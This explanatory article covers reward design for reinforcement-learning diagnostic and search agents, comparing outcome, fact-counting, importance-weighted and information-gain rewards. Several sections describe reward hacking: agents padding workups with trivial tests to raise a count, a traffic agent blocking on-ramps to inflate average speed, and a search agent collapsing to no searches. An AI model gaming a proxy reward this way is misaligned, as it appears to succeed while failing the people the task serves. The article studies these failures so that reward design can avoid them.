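# Rewarding information-seeking agents: counting facts versus weighting them by importance

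## What is an information-seeking agent, and how is it rewarded?

An information-seeking agent is a model that acts to obtain information before it gives an answer or makes a decision. Examples include a research assistant that searches the web before it answers a question and a diagnostic program that orders blood tests and scans. Most current agents are large language models, and developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The designer has to decide whether the reward should depend only on the final answer or also on the evidence the agent gathers and, if the evidence counts, whether every fact should earn the same reward.

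### The patient and the hidden record

In *Learning What Matters*, a 2026 preprint, Li, Shung and Stadie assembled rare-disease cases for training and testing diagnostic agents. One patient is a 76-year-old man who has had a week of abdominal pain and nausea and is vomiting bile. His CT scan shows a fistula, an abnormal passage, between the gallbladder and the duodenum (the first stretch of the small intestine). An endoscopy, which uses a camera passed into the upper gut, shows an 8-centimetre gallstone stuck in the duodenum. The diagnosis is Bouveret syndrome, in which a gallstone escapes through a fistula and blocks the way out of the stomach. The record also includes a lipase level of 394 units per litre, against a normal maximum of 63, which would ordinarily suggest an inflamed pancreas.

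The agent starts with little more than the patient's complaint. On each turn it writes one line, either a diagnostic action ("CT of the abdomen") or a final diagnosis. It has no menu of tests or list of diagnoses to pick from. A second language model, the simulator, has the whole record in its prompt and writes back what the test would have shown. The case ends when the agent names a diagnosis or reaches the limit of seven turns.

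One run through the case is an episode. The full sequence of the agent's actions and the observations they returned is a trajectory, which many papers call a rollout. The setting is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), because the agent never sees the true state (here the complete record), only the pieces that its own actions bring up. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats partial observability as a dividing line between the training of agents and older reinforcement learning for language models, in which the model reads one prompt and writes one response.

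Since the state is out of sight, the agent's next move can depend only on the history so far. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write the history at step t as

h_t = (x, o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where x is the task, each o is an observation and each a is an action. The policy π is the rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action. For a language model the policy is the model itself, since its weights fix how likely it is to write "CT of the abdomen" after a given history. Training changes the weights to raise the expected reward, the average of R(τ) over the trajectories τ that the policy produces.

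The goal is for the patient to get the right treatment, for reasons that the evidence supports. A training run cannot measure that. Li and colleagues draw 48 trajectories for every update of the model, and each one needs a score straight away. Designers therefore use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Even "the diagnosis was correct" is a proxy. In this study, a language model compares the agent's diagnosis with the one on record and returns 1 or 0. For the more common abdominal diseases, the researchers consulted a physician and chose to judge diagnoses by the treatment they call for. For example, "acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder) counts as wrong if the record says gangrenous cholecystitis, because the gangrenous form needs urgent surgery. The grade still doesn't depend on the evidence behind the diagnosis, so an agent that guessed Bouveret syndrome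 from the complaint alone would get the same 1 as an agent that had found the gallstone.

### From rewards to a better policy: GRPO

A training algorithm converts the reward, which is a number, into changes to the model. The dominant algorithm for search agents, and the one Li and colleagues use, is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to predict the reward, and measures each attempt against that prediction. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same task with one another, so it doesn't need the second model.

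1. Run the current policy several times on one case. Sampling has some randomness in it, so the trajectories differ. Li and colleagues draw eight per case; *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question.
2. Score each trajectory, which gives rewards R_1 to R_G for a group of size G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage: A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation.
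5. Apply A_i to every token (word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in trajectory i. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it. The simulator's text stays out of the calculation, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can shift the policy.

Suppose the agent runs the Bouveret case four times and receives a reward of 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The trajectories below are invented for illustration.

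| Trajectory | Tests ordered | Diagnosis given | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liver panel, CT, endoscopy | Bouveret syndrome | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | CT | Duodenal tumour | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | Lipase | Acute pancreatitis | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | Physical examination | Gastroenteritis | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The advantages add up to zero, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that they always do. GRPO therefore gives a trajectory a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group's mean. If two of the four had been correct, each correct one would have received +1 instead of +1.73, because the advantage of a correct trajectory is larger when fewer in its group are correct.

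### Why the final answer is a weak signal

In B, the CT scan revealed the fistula, one of the findings that establish the diagnosis, but the agent then misinterpreted the findings. C produced only a single misleading blood value. B and C both get −0.58, so the update discourages ordering the CT in B just as it discourages ordering the lipase in C. Within A, the normal liver panel contributed nothing, yet it receives the same +1.73 as the endoscopy that found the stone.

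The credit assignment problem is working out which actions deserve credit for a result, and it gets harder as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that agents' trajectories often run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that a wrong tool call at turn 3 then draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. *TRACE* (2026) describes the same problem in failed searches, which may contain many useful steps before the mistake that made them fail. The problem is relatively mild in a seven-turn workup.

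An outcome reward is still right on average. If ordering a CT helps, CTs will appear more often in successful trajectories than in failed ones, and over enough cases the positive updates should outweigh the negative ones. But this takes many cases, because a 0-or-1 grade carries at most one bit of information about an entire workup. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists this poor use of samples among the main weaknesses of outcome rewards for search agents.

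Training on outcomes can also improve results without improving the typical step. Zhu and colleagues placed a base model and its GRPO-trained version in identical intermediate states, sampled 16 actions from each and scored the actions. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of states on a coding task and 42.8% on FrozenLake, a small navigation game. It still completed more tasks, and it seems this was mostly because it recovered better from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose better than the base model in about two thirds of states on both tasks. When they cut the number of turns, its advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. An agent with seven turns for a diagnostic workup has little room to recover from a badly chosen test, but how far these results apply there is a guess, because the model was small and neither of the tasks with step scores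 looks much like diagnosis.

A second problem appears when every trajectory in a group fails. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation so that the division still works.) The case contributes nothing to the update, however close one of the attempts came. A group in which every trajectory succeeds is equally useless. If the policy solves a case with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of a useless group is

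p^G + (1 − p)^G

as Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Mixed Groups*, set out for agents that search the web. With eight attempts and p = 0.5 the chance is below 1%. With p = 0.05 it is 66%, and by then the agent has already run all the searches. Rare diseases look like natural territory for this. One of the two base models in Li and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B, diagnosed 34.9% of the rare cases correctly before training, and an average like that can easily conceal many cases with p close to zero.

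Researchers call a reward sparse when it arrives only at the end of an episode, and it provides the least signal when it is also nearly always zero. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in agents that handle customer calls by voice. With groups of four and a reward for task success only, just 16% of groups produced any change to the model. The researchers then added 0.1 for each tool call that executed successfully and subtracted 0.1 for each that failed. Four failed customer calls that had all scored 0 might now score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, which under the formula above gives advantages of roughly +1.18, −1.52, +0.51 and −0.17. The share of groups with a usable signal rose to 99.6%, and the trained agent's success rate on a separate voice benchmark rose from 24% to 53%. However, a tool call that executes successfully receives the 0.1 bonus even if its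 result is irrelevant to the caller's problem.

Partial credit does not always help, either. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares a reward for exactly correct answers with two that also give credit for overlapping words. The exact-match reward produced the smallest updates with every random seed, which is consistent with most groups scoring all zeros, but the experiment did not log the within-group spread needed to confirm this. Even so, among completed trajectories, all three agents did best with two searches, and there the exact-match agent was the most accurate, at 0.386 against 0.378 and 0.341. These figures are weak evidence for a ranking because they leave out unfinished trajectories, which were more common under some rewards than others, but they do count against assuming that a denser reward must give a better agent.

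The effect of an outcome reward on how much evidence an agent collects is also unsettled. Li and colleagues argue that an agent trained on accuracy alone drifts into ordering everything, because its reward doesn't separate critical findings from noise. That is plausible, but their comparisons include no agent trained that way. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) documents the opposite failure. Between steps 300 and 400 of training on an outcome reward, the share of runs in which a search agent made no search at all rose from 0.5% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, and then to 19.2% by step 500, while the share of runs that ended in an answer rose to over 99%. This is an extreme case of premature commitment, which means deciding before gathering the evidence needed to justify the decision. It is one training setup and may be unusual, but a reward that depends only on the answer doesn't directly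 control how much evidence the agent gathers, so the amount can drift in either direction.

### Four families of reward

Researchers have tried four families of reward. An outcome reward depends on the final diagnosis, sometimes with a deduction for the steps taken. A recall reward is the share of the record's atomic facts that the agent discovered. Atomic facts are single findings stated without interpretation, and the Bouveret patient's record yields twelve. Each counts equally, so the normal liver panel counts for as much as the fistula. An importance-weighted reward, such as the one in Li and colleagues' method SIFT, counts each discovered fact in proportion to a score of its importance to the decision, so the fistula counts for far more than the liver panel. An information-gain reward needs no list of facts and is based on how much an observation reduces uncertainty. Wang and colleagues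 measure this by how much each search raises the model's own probability of producing the correct answer.

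## Why does a reward that counts facts lead an agent to collect marginal ones?

If F is the set of atomic facts in a case's record and D(τ) is the set that the agent discovered along trajectory τ, the recall reward is

R_recall(τ) = |D(τ)| / |F|

where the bars give the number of facts in a set. Suppose the agent has so far discovered the set D, and its next action returns a set of facts N. Some of N may be old news. The action raises the reward by

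(|D ∪ N| − |D|) / |F| = |N \ D| / |F|

where N \ D is the part of N that the agent had not seen before. Each new fact earns 1/|F| and a repeated fact earns nothing. The reward therefore ranks actions only by how many new facts they return, and a test that returns many trivial facts beats a test that returns a few decisive ones.

### A blood panel against a scan

The size of this effect depends on how much of a case is trivial. For the common abdominal diseases, Li and colleagues used MIMIC-CDM, a collection of real emergency department cases. Each case has 131 facts on average, and the language model that scored their importance rated 88% of them irrelevant to the diagnosis. That is about 115 irrelevant facts per case and 16 that matter at least a little.

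If a routine blood panel reveals 20 irrelevant values and a scan reveals three decisive findings, the panel adds 20/131 = 0.153 to the reward and the scan adds 3/131 = 0.023. The agent therefore gets about 6.7 times as much reward for ordering the panel. An agent that found only the 115 irrelevant facts would score 0.88, while one that found only the 16 relevant facts would score 0.12.

A penalty for each step does little to change this. The reward in SIFT deducts 0.05 × t/7 for a workup of t steps, or 1/140 (about 0.0071) per step. If the recall reward had the same penalty, a step would increase the total reward whenever it returned more than |F|/140 new facts. In an average record, a single irrelevant fact is enough because it adds 0.0076. In the largest MIMIC-CDM record, which has 401 facts, a step has to return at least three.

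Adding a reward for accuracy helps more, but the agent can still gain by collecting marginal facts. If the total reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis plus the recall reward, and the agent has one turn left for a test, ordering the panel instead of the scan adds 0.13 to the recall reward. This raises the expected total as long as it lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis by less than 13 percentage points.

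The yields of the two tests in these sums are invented for illustration. A real scan would score better on this measure than the example suggests, because the fact lists for MIMIC-CDM keep negative findings such as "no free air", so a CT report also contains many marginal facts.

The yields also depend on how the record is written. MIMIC-CDM stores each laboratory value as a separate entry, so each value counts as a fact. In the published case report of the Bouveret patient, a single sentence describes the liver values as normal, so together they count as one fact. The CT accounts for seven of that record's twelve facts, including the fistula, so it would earn 0.58 against 0.08 for the liver panel. Counting favors the right test there because the person who wrote up the case had already left out most of what didn't matter. Counting goes wrong when trivial facts are plentiful and arrive in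 large batches, as they do in hospital records.

The harm to the patient depends on the limit on turns. With no limit, an agent that maximises recall would order every test, including the panel and the scan, so it would eventually find the decisive facts but would also put the patient through needless tests. An agent with seven turns can order at most six tests, because it needs a turn to name a diagnosis. The recall reward then favours the six tests that together reveal the most new facts, which may not include the scan.

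### What GRPO does with a tie

GRPO compares trajectories from the same case, so |F| is the same for the whole group. It cancels when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. With a pure recall reward, the advantage of trajectory i is

A_i = (|D_i| − mean of |D|) / standard deviation of |D|

so training on the share of facts is the same as training on the raw count.

The effect is clearest when the reward also includes accuracy and every trajectory in the group is correct. The four invented workups below assume a record of 131 facts and a reward equal to recall plus 1 for a correct diagnosis.

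| Trajectory | Facts discovered | Decisive facts among them | Diagnosis | Advantage, accuracy only | Advantage, accuracy plus recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 15 | 4 | Correct | 0 | −1.41 |
| F | 35 | 4 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| G | 35 | 3 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| H | 55 | 3 | Correct | 0 | +1.41 |

The model learns nothing from this group if the reward measures only accuracy. Adding recall to the reward makes everything the agent wrote in H more likely and everything it wrote in E less likely, even though E reached the same diagnosis with fewer tests and more decisive evidence.

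Making the recall term small doesn't prevent this in tied groups. If the designer multiplies recall by 0.01, the differences between the rewards shrink a hundredfold, but so does the standard deviation they are divided by, and the advantages are still −1.41 and +1.41. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but it matters only if the differences become tiny too.) The size of the term does matter in a mixed group. If F and G had been wrong, the full-sized recall term would give E an advantage of +0.68, H +1.28, and F and G −0.98 each. With recall multiplied by 0.01, E and H would both be very close to +1.

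The same thing happens when every trajectory is wrong, as is common on hard cases. With a recall term, those groups train the agent only to cover more of the record. Some of that is useful, since a failed workup that found the decisive scan result deserves some credit. But the credit depends on how many facts the agent collects, so a failed workup with three laboratory panels gets more than one with the decisive scan. The recall term therefore has the most influence on cases that are very easy or very hard for the current model.

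Li and colleagues trained one agent on recall, and its behaviour fits this account. It discovered more of the record than the other agents did and collected more low-value evidence.

### Counting rewards in published systems

Other teams have trained question-asking agents with rewards that count something, usually mixed with other terms. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built DoctorAgent-RL, a model with 7 billion parameters that interviews a simulated patient and then gives a diagnosis and a treatment recommendation. Its reward is a sum of three terms:

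R = R_accuracy + R_information + R_compliance

- R_accuracy = 5 × (F1 of the diagnosis + F1 of the recommendation), where F1 is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words overlap with the reference answer.
- R_information = +1 for each question that the patient answers normally and −2 for each question that the patient refuses to answer.
- R_compliance = −2 for each badly formatted question and −5 if the agent gives no diagnosis within the allowed turns.

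This reward counts answered questions instead of facts, but it also doesn't depend on what the answers contain. An answered question about a rash earns 1 whether or not a rash is relevant to the case. That is as much reward as the agent gets for improving the F1 of the diagnosis by 0.2. There is no penalty for using more turns until the limit, so another question always increases the information term, as long as the patient will answer it. Extra questions stop improving the diagnosis much sooner. As Feng and colleagues allowed more turns, scores rose quickly at first and then flattened, which they attributed to the patient having little of value left to reveal.

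The number of turns is the closest measure we have of whether the agent asked too much, and it doesn't suggest that it did. In the ablations, a version that only imitated recorded consultations, with no reinforcement learning, took the most turns and scored 6.5% lower than the full system. A version trained by reinforcement learning alone took the fewest. We would expect the opposite if the +1 had dominated training. The penalty for running out of turns may have limited the +1's effect, since each training episode had a random limit of between 2 and 10 turns. But a turn count doesn't measure how many of the answers mattered, and none of the ablations removes the information term, so that term's effect on the agent is unknown.

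Verma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards*, trained models to take a patient's history. Their method, Information Gain Fine-Tuning, starts from a list of clinical entities for each patient, such as symptoms and their timing, with 10 to 15 entities in a typical training case. It scores a question a by

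IG(a) = Σ [1 − H(p_e)], summed over the entities e not yet revealed

Here p_e is the estimated probability that the question will reveal entity e, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no event. Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Each hidden entity therefore contributes at most 1 bit, which makes the sum a kind of soft count.

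The reward counts entities, weighting each by the clinical importance of its category, and adds 0.3 times a quality score from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which judges the question on five qualities, including clinical relevance and specificity. The reward would still be too high for a question that collects several minor entities in a heavily weighted category, because every entity within a category counts the same. "Comprehensiveness", another of the five qualities, also favors such questions.

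The printed formula also gives a question with a 5% chance of revealing an entity the same 0.71 bits as a question with a 95% chance, because entropy is symmetrical. A question with an even chance earns nothing. The method keeps all probabilities between 5% and 95%, so a question unrelated to everything in the record could earn the maximum. If the code follows the formula, the quality score must provide most of the incentive to ask relevant questions.

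Verma and colleagues came closer than Feng and colleagues to measuring over-collection. They had each interview written up as a history, split the history into single statements and compared these with a reference. Recall is the share of reference statements that the history captured, and precision is the share of the history's statements that match the reference. An agent that learned to pad its interviews should gain recall and lose precision. Both measures rose for both models on both test sets, although several gains were no larger than the spread between training runs. On the test cases most like the training ones, the better model's recall rose from 0.584 to 0.611 and its precision from 0.297 to 0.329.

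The gain in precision is some evidence that a reward for coverage need not fill an interview with unimportant facts. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because precision here is a poor measure of importance. In a sample interview with a 55-year-old woman who had fatigue and tingling after a year on a vegan diet, the history captured all six reference statements, but 20 of its 26 statements matched nothing in the reference. Those 20 included her stable weight, but also the fact that the tingling was in her hands and feet, which a doctor considering vitamin B12 deficiency would want to know. The cause of the gain is also unclear. The experiments compare trained models with untrained ones and other systems but never remove a term from the reward, so the gain could have come from the count, the category weights or the quality score.

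A third design comes from outside medicine. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used writing tasks set by professionals in 25 fields, such as planning a mathematics course for seven-year-olds. They hid the recommended procedure and the required format from the model, which could ask a simulated user up to five questions before another model wrote the document. Each question q_t earned an evidence-sentence reward:

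r_t = 1 if the answer to q_t draws on at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise

Capping the reward at 1 per question removes the extra reward for revealing many facts at once, so the blood panel and the scan would earn the same. But a minor formatting requirement still earns as much as the one that determines whether the document is useful. As printed, the formula also leaves a sentence on the hidden list after the user has revealed it, so the agent could earn a second point by asking about the same thing again.

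Documents written after the trained model's questions met 65% of the items on the checklist, against 50% for the same model before training. Human annotators preferred its questions to those of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 62% of comparisons and preferred o3-mini's in 20%. Its scores kept rising up to the fifth question, while GPT-4o's levelled off after three, so it showed no sign of wasting turns at this length. However, Huang and colleagues did not measure how many questions were trivial or repeated. With only five questions to ask and a few hidden sentences to find, the model also had little room to over-collect.

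None of these three studies trained the same agent with and without the counting term. They show that designers use such rewards and that agents trained on them can perform well. The argument that counting causes over-collection therefore depends on the incentives and on Li and colleagues' comparison.

### When can optimising a proxy lower the true objective?

Researchers call it reward hacking when training on an imperfect proxy leads to poor results on the real goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_true(π) be the true reward that policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if the agent could adopt two policies, π and π′, for which

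J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

A change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. For a diagnostic agent with one test left, switching from ordering the scan to ordering the panel is such a change.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the designer simplifies the reward to 1 point per room. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) to cleaning only the kitchen (1 point), although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two together only 2.5. If the kitchen had been worth 2, the simplified reward would have been safe, because any larger set of rooms would have been worth more than any smaller set.

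The same condition applies to facts, and a hospital record is far from meeting it. If most facts are worth nothing, any two worthless facts form a larger set than a single decisive finding but are worth less. However, an agent chooses tests, each of which returns a bundle of facts, and can't pick the facts individually. If the tests with the decisive findings also returned the largest bundles, the agent would have few opportunities to raise its fact count while doing worse on the actual goal. The Bouveret patient's CT is roughly such a test.

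A reward that weights facts by importance is almost certainly hackable too. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rate all policies the same and those that rank them exactly as the true reward does. Language models choose their actions with probabilities, and no reward that anyone has written for diagnosis will rank every policy perfectly. Skalse and colleagues caution, however, that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice, since training may not come across the bad policies. The risk depends on how easily training can find a policy that does well on the proxy and badly on the goal. If every fact earns the same reward, training only has to find the policy of ordering laboratory panels.

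Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that definition too strict to be useful and propose one that starts from a base policy, such as the model before training. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives like a human. An agent trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the motorway on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but stopped the cars behind them from getting on. The true reward, which is minus the total travel time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. In all five of their test environments, training on the proxy lowered the true reward below the base policy's level.

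They also prove a bound on how far a proxy can be trusted. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the trained policy's situations and actions have drifted from those of the base policy. Suppose training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. With r = 0.5, the bound guarantees some true improvement while χ² is below 1.33. With r = 0.9 it does so up to about 5.3. Past that point the true reward may go up or down.

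This definition of hacking plausibly explains why rewarding recall looks sensible at first. In an untrained model's workups, finding more facts probably does go with better diagnoses, because a thorough workup picks up the decisive findings along with everything else. Training on the count can then break this correlation by favouring workups that the untrained model rarely produced, such as six laboratory panels in a row. However, the recall-trained agent is hacking under this definition only if it diagnoses worse than the model it started from, which is a more serious failure than doing worse than an agent with a better reward.

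The bound also suggests penalising drift from the base policy. DoctorAgent-RL's training objective includes such a penalty. The objective that Li and colleagues print limits the size of each update but does not penalise total drift. The usual penalty compares the probabilities that the trained and base policies give to each action, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that it brought no real improvement over the base policy in two of their five environments. In a long episode, small changes to each action can add up to very different situations. These changes have less time to add up in a seven-turn diagnostic workup than in most of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, but the agent's early tests still determine what it knows when it chooses later ones.

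## How does an importance-weighted reward work?

An importance-weighted reward has the same form as the recall reward, except that each fact f has a weight w_f:

CR(τ) = (total weight of the facts in D(τ)) / (total weight of the facts in F)

Li and colleagues call this ratio criticality recall and the weights criticality weights. If all the weights were equal, criticality recall would be the same as the recall reward. If 20 laboratory values have weight 0, a blood panel that returns them adds nothing to the reward. So the incentive depends almost entirely on where the weights come from. In SIFT (Score-based Information-weighted Fact Training), language models list the facts and set the weights before training begins.

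### From a record to a weighted list

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, reads each rare-disease case report and lists the atomic facts from test results and physical examinations, leaving out the patient's own account of the symptoms, demographic details and medical history. The MIMIC-CDM records are much longer, so the researchers split them up. The model extracts facts from the physical examination with one prompt and from each radiology report in a separate call, so that the findings of one scan don't crowd out those of another. A program copies the laboratory values from the database.

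The list omits symptoms and history, so an agent can't earn credit for finding out about them. This omission matters less because the agent receives the presenting complaint at the start and is instructed not to question the patient directly.

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then scores the facts. It sees the correct diagnosis, the initial presentation and the complete list, and it gives each fact one of four scores:

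- 0: the fact is irrelevant, incidental or normal, or it contradicts the diagnosis.
- 1: the fact fits the diagnosis but would barely change a doctor's confidence on its own.
- 2: the fact strongly supports the diagnosis but is far from sufficient by itself.
- 3: the fact is a hallmark finding that, together with the initial presentation, makes the diagnosis highly likely.

When the model is unsure between two scores, it has to choose the lower one.

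Knowing the diagnosis changes the scores a great deal. The Bouveret patient's lipase was more than six times the normal maximum, but it scores 0. It would be a hallmark finding in a patient with pancreatitis, because the guidelines treat three times the maximum as a diagnostic criterion. A scorer that didn't know the diagnosis could easily have given it a 3, rewarding the agent for the one result that points to the wrong disease. But a scorer that knows the diagnosis will also usually give a 0 to a normal result that rules out a dangerous alternative, even though a doctor who doesn't yet know the diagnosis may need that result.

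For the MIMIC-CDM cases, the researchers also give GPT-5.1 diagnostic criteria from clinical guidelines and a rule that negative findings score 0 by default. But "no free air" scores 1 if the diagnosis is uncomplicated diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), because the absence of air helps show that the bowel hasn't perforated.

All of this happens once per case, before training. During training, a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the log of each trajectory alongside the list of facts and returns the numbers of those that came up. A fact counts only if it appears in a test result or follows directly from one, and it counts only once.

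The matching step also limits the damage from a flaw in the simulator, which sometimes makes up a result when the agent orders a test that isn't in the record. One patient had swallowed mercury, and his record contained only a urine measurement. In 16 runs where the agent ordered a blood test instead, the simulator returned values from 2.3 to 185 micrograms per litre. A made-up result normally matches nothing on the list, so it earns no reward, but it can still mislead the agent about the diagnosis.

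### The Bouveret record, counted and weighted

The Bouveret patient's twelve facts have a total weight of 16. Four have a weight of 0, three have a weight of 1, two have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 3. The table groups them by the procedure that reveals them.

| Procedure | Facts revealed | Recall | Weights of the facts | Criticality recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 2 | 0.167 | 0, 0 | 0 |
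| CT | 7 | 0.583 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Endoscopy | 2 | 0.167 | 1, 3 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Attempt to break up the stone | 1 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |

The laboratory tests and the endoscopy are worth the same when facts are counted, but when facts are weighted by importance, the laboratory tests are worth nothing and the endoscopy, which revealed the stone, is worth a quarter of the total. The CT is worth the most either way. The last row is a treatment, which the agent isn't allowed to order, so a perfect diagnostic workup has a recall of only 11/12 but a criticality recall of 1.

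The weights matter more in a long hospital record. In the earlier comparison of a blood panel with a scan, the recall reward was 0.153 for the panel and 0.023 for the scan. If the record's 16 relevant facts have a total weight of 32 and the scan's three decisive findings weigh 3 each, the importance-weighted reward is 9/32 = 0.28 for the scan and 0 for the panel.

Adding up the scores treats them as quantities, so three facts of weight 1 count as much as one hallmark finding. For the Bouveret patient, the collapsed gallbladder, the stretched oesophagus and the ulcer around the stone together add as much to the reward as the fistula. But GPT-5.1 had no instruction to make a 3 exactly three times as important as a 1, and the four definitions only rank the facts.

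### The full reward

Criticality recall is one ingredient of the reward on which SIFT trains the agent:

R(τ) = (α · CR(τ) + β) · acc + η · CR(τ) − λ · t/T

- acc is 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 otherwise.
- β = 0.5 is the fixed part of the reward for a correct diagnosis. Without it, an agent that got the diagnosis right on thin evidence would earn almost nothing.
- α = 1 sets how much the evidence adds to a correct diagnosis.
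- η sets how much the evidence earns whether or not the diagnosis is correct. It is 0 in every configuration except one, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on rare diseases with η = 0.2.
- λ = 0.05 sets the penalty for using t of the T = 7 steps, which is the 1/140 per step mentioned earlier.

Output in the wrong format reduces the reward by a further 0.3. The formula gives the rewards below for the Bouveret patient, if the diagnosis counts as a step.

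| Evidence gathered | Steps | CR | Correct, η = 0 | Wrong, η = 0 | Wrong, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Laboratory tests | 2 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| CT | 2 | 0.75 | 1.24 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| CT and endoscopy | 3 | 1 | 1.48 | −0.02 | 0.18 |

A lucky guess therefore earns 0.49, compared with 1.48 for the workup with CT and endoscopy. Each point of weight in this record adds 0.0625 to the reward after a correct diagnosis, nearly nine times the penalty for a step.

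The weights also change how GRPO treats a group in which every diagnosis is correct. In the earlier example of four correct workups, adding recall to the reward favoured H, which had the most facts, over E, which had more decisive ones. Suppose instead that each decisive fact scores 3 and the others score 0, so the number of irrelevant facts has no effect. If the four workups took the same number of steps, E and F, with four decisive facts each, now get +1, and G and H, with three each, get −1.

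### Why evidence earns nothing after a wrong diagnosis

When η is 0, the formula multiplies criticality recall by acc, so a wrong diagnosis wipes out all credit for evidence. If p is the chance that the agent's diagnosis will be correct, the expected reward is

p × (CR + 0.5) − 0.05 × t/7

The agent still has a reason to look for evidence in a hard case, because good evidence raises p. But the direct credit for that evidence shrinks as p falls. A workup that finds the fistula and the stone but ends in the wrong diagnosis gets no more reward than one that finds nothing.

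The case for this gate is that credit for evidence alone can reinforce behaviour that leads to wrong answers. The best support comes from *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which trained web-search agents to answer questions that require several linked facts. A correct answer earned 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for the share of those facts that the agent had identified, backed with citations and connected to its answer. A wrong answer earned 0. The team then retrained its smaller agent (4 billion parameters) so that wrong answers could also earn the evidence credit. Its accuracy fell from 17.5% to 13.3% on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, and from 54.0% to 40.3% on another search benchmark. On all four benchmarks it did worse than the same model before any reinforcement learning.

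Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to groups with few correct answers. If seven of eight trajectories are wrong, the average reward is low, and a wrong trajectory with plenty of evidence can score above that average. GRPO then makes everything in that trajectory more likely, including the wrong answer.

Giving partial credit to wrong answers can sometimes help. The same experiments include E-GRPO, an existing method that gives partial credit only to wrong answers, for the relevant names the agent came across. At the longer of two context lengths, E-GRPO beat training on outcomes alone in five of eight comparisons, though it lost to the gated reward in all eight.

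With η = 0.2, SIFT gives a wrong diagnosis at most 0.2 and a correct one in the right format at least 0.45, so a wrong trajectory never ranks above a correct one in the right format. In the first section's group of four, only trajectory A was correct, and B had ordered the CT but misread it. With η = 0, the SIFT reward gives the same advantages as a plain grade, +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. With η = 0.2, B gets −0.43 and the two trajectories that found nothing useful get −0.65. The update still discourages B's CT, but less than it discourages C's lipase test.

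The difference is larger when all the diagnoses are wrong. With η = 0, only the step penalty separates such trajectories, and GRPO scales up small differences. Suppose two agents give up after two steps without finding anything, and two others find the Bouveret patient's CT evidence but are still wrong after six steps. The first pair gets +1 and the second −1, so the agent learns to give up early. With η = 0.2, the signs swap. Li and colleagues don't explain why they used 0.2 only for Qwen3-32B on rare diseases, but it was the weaker of their two base models there, so groups with no correct diagnosis were probably more common.

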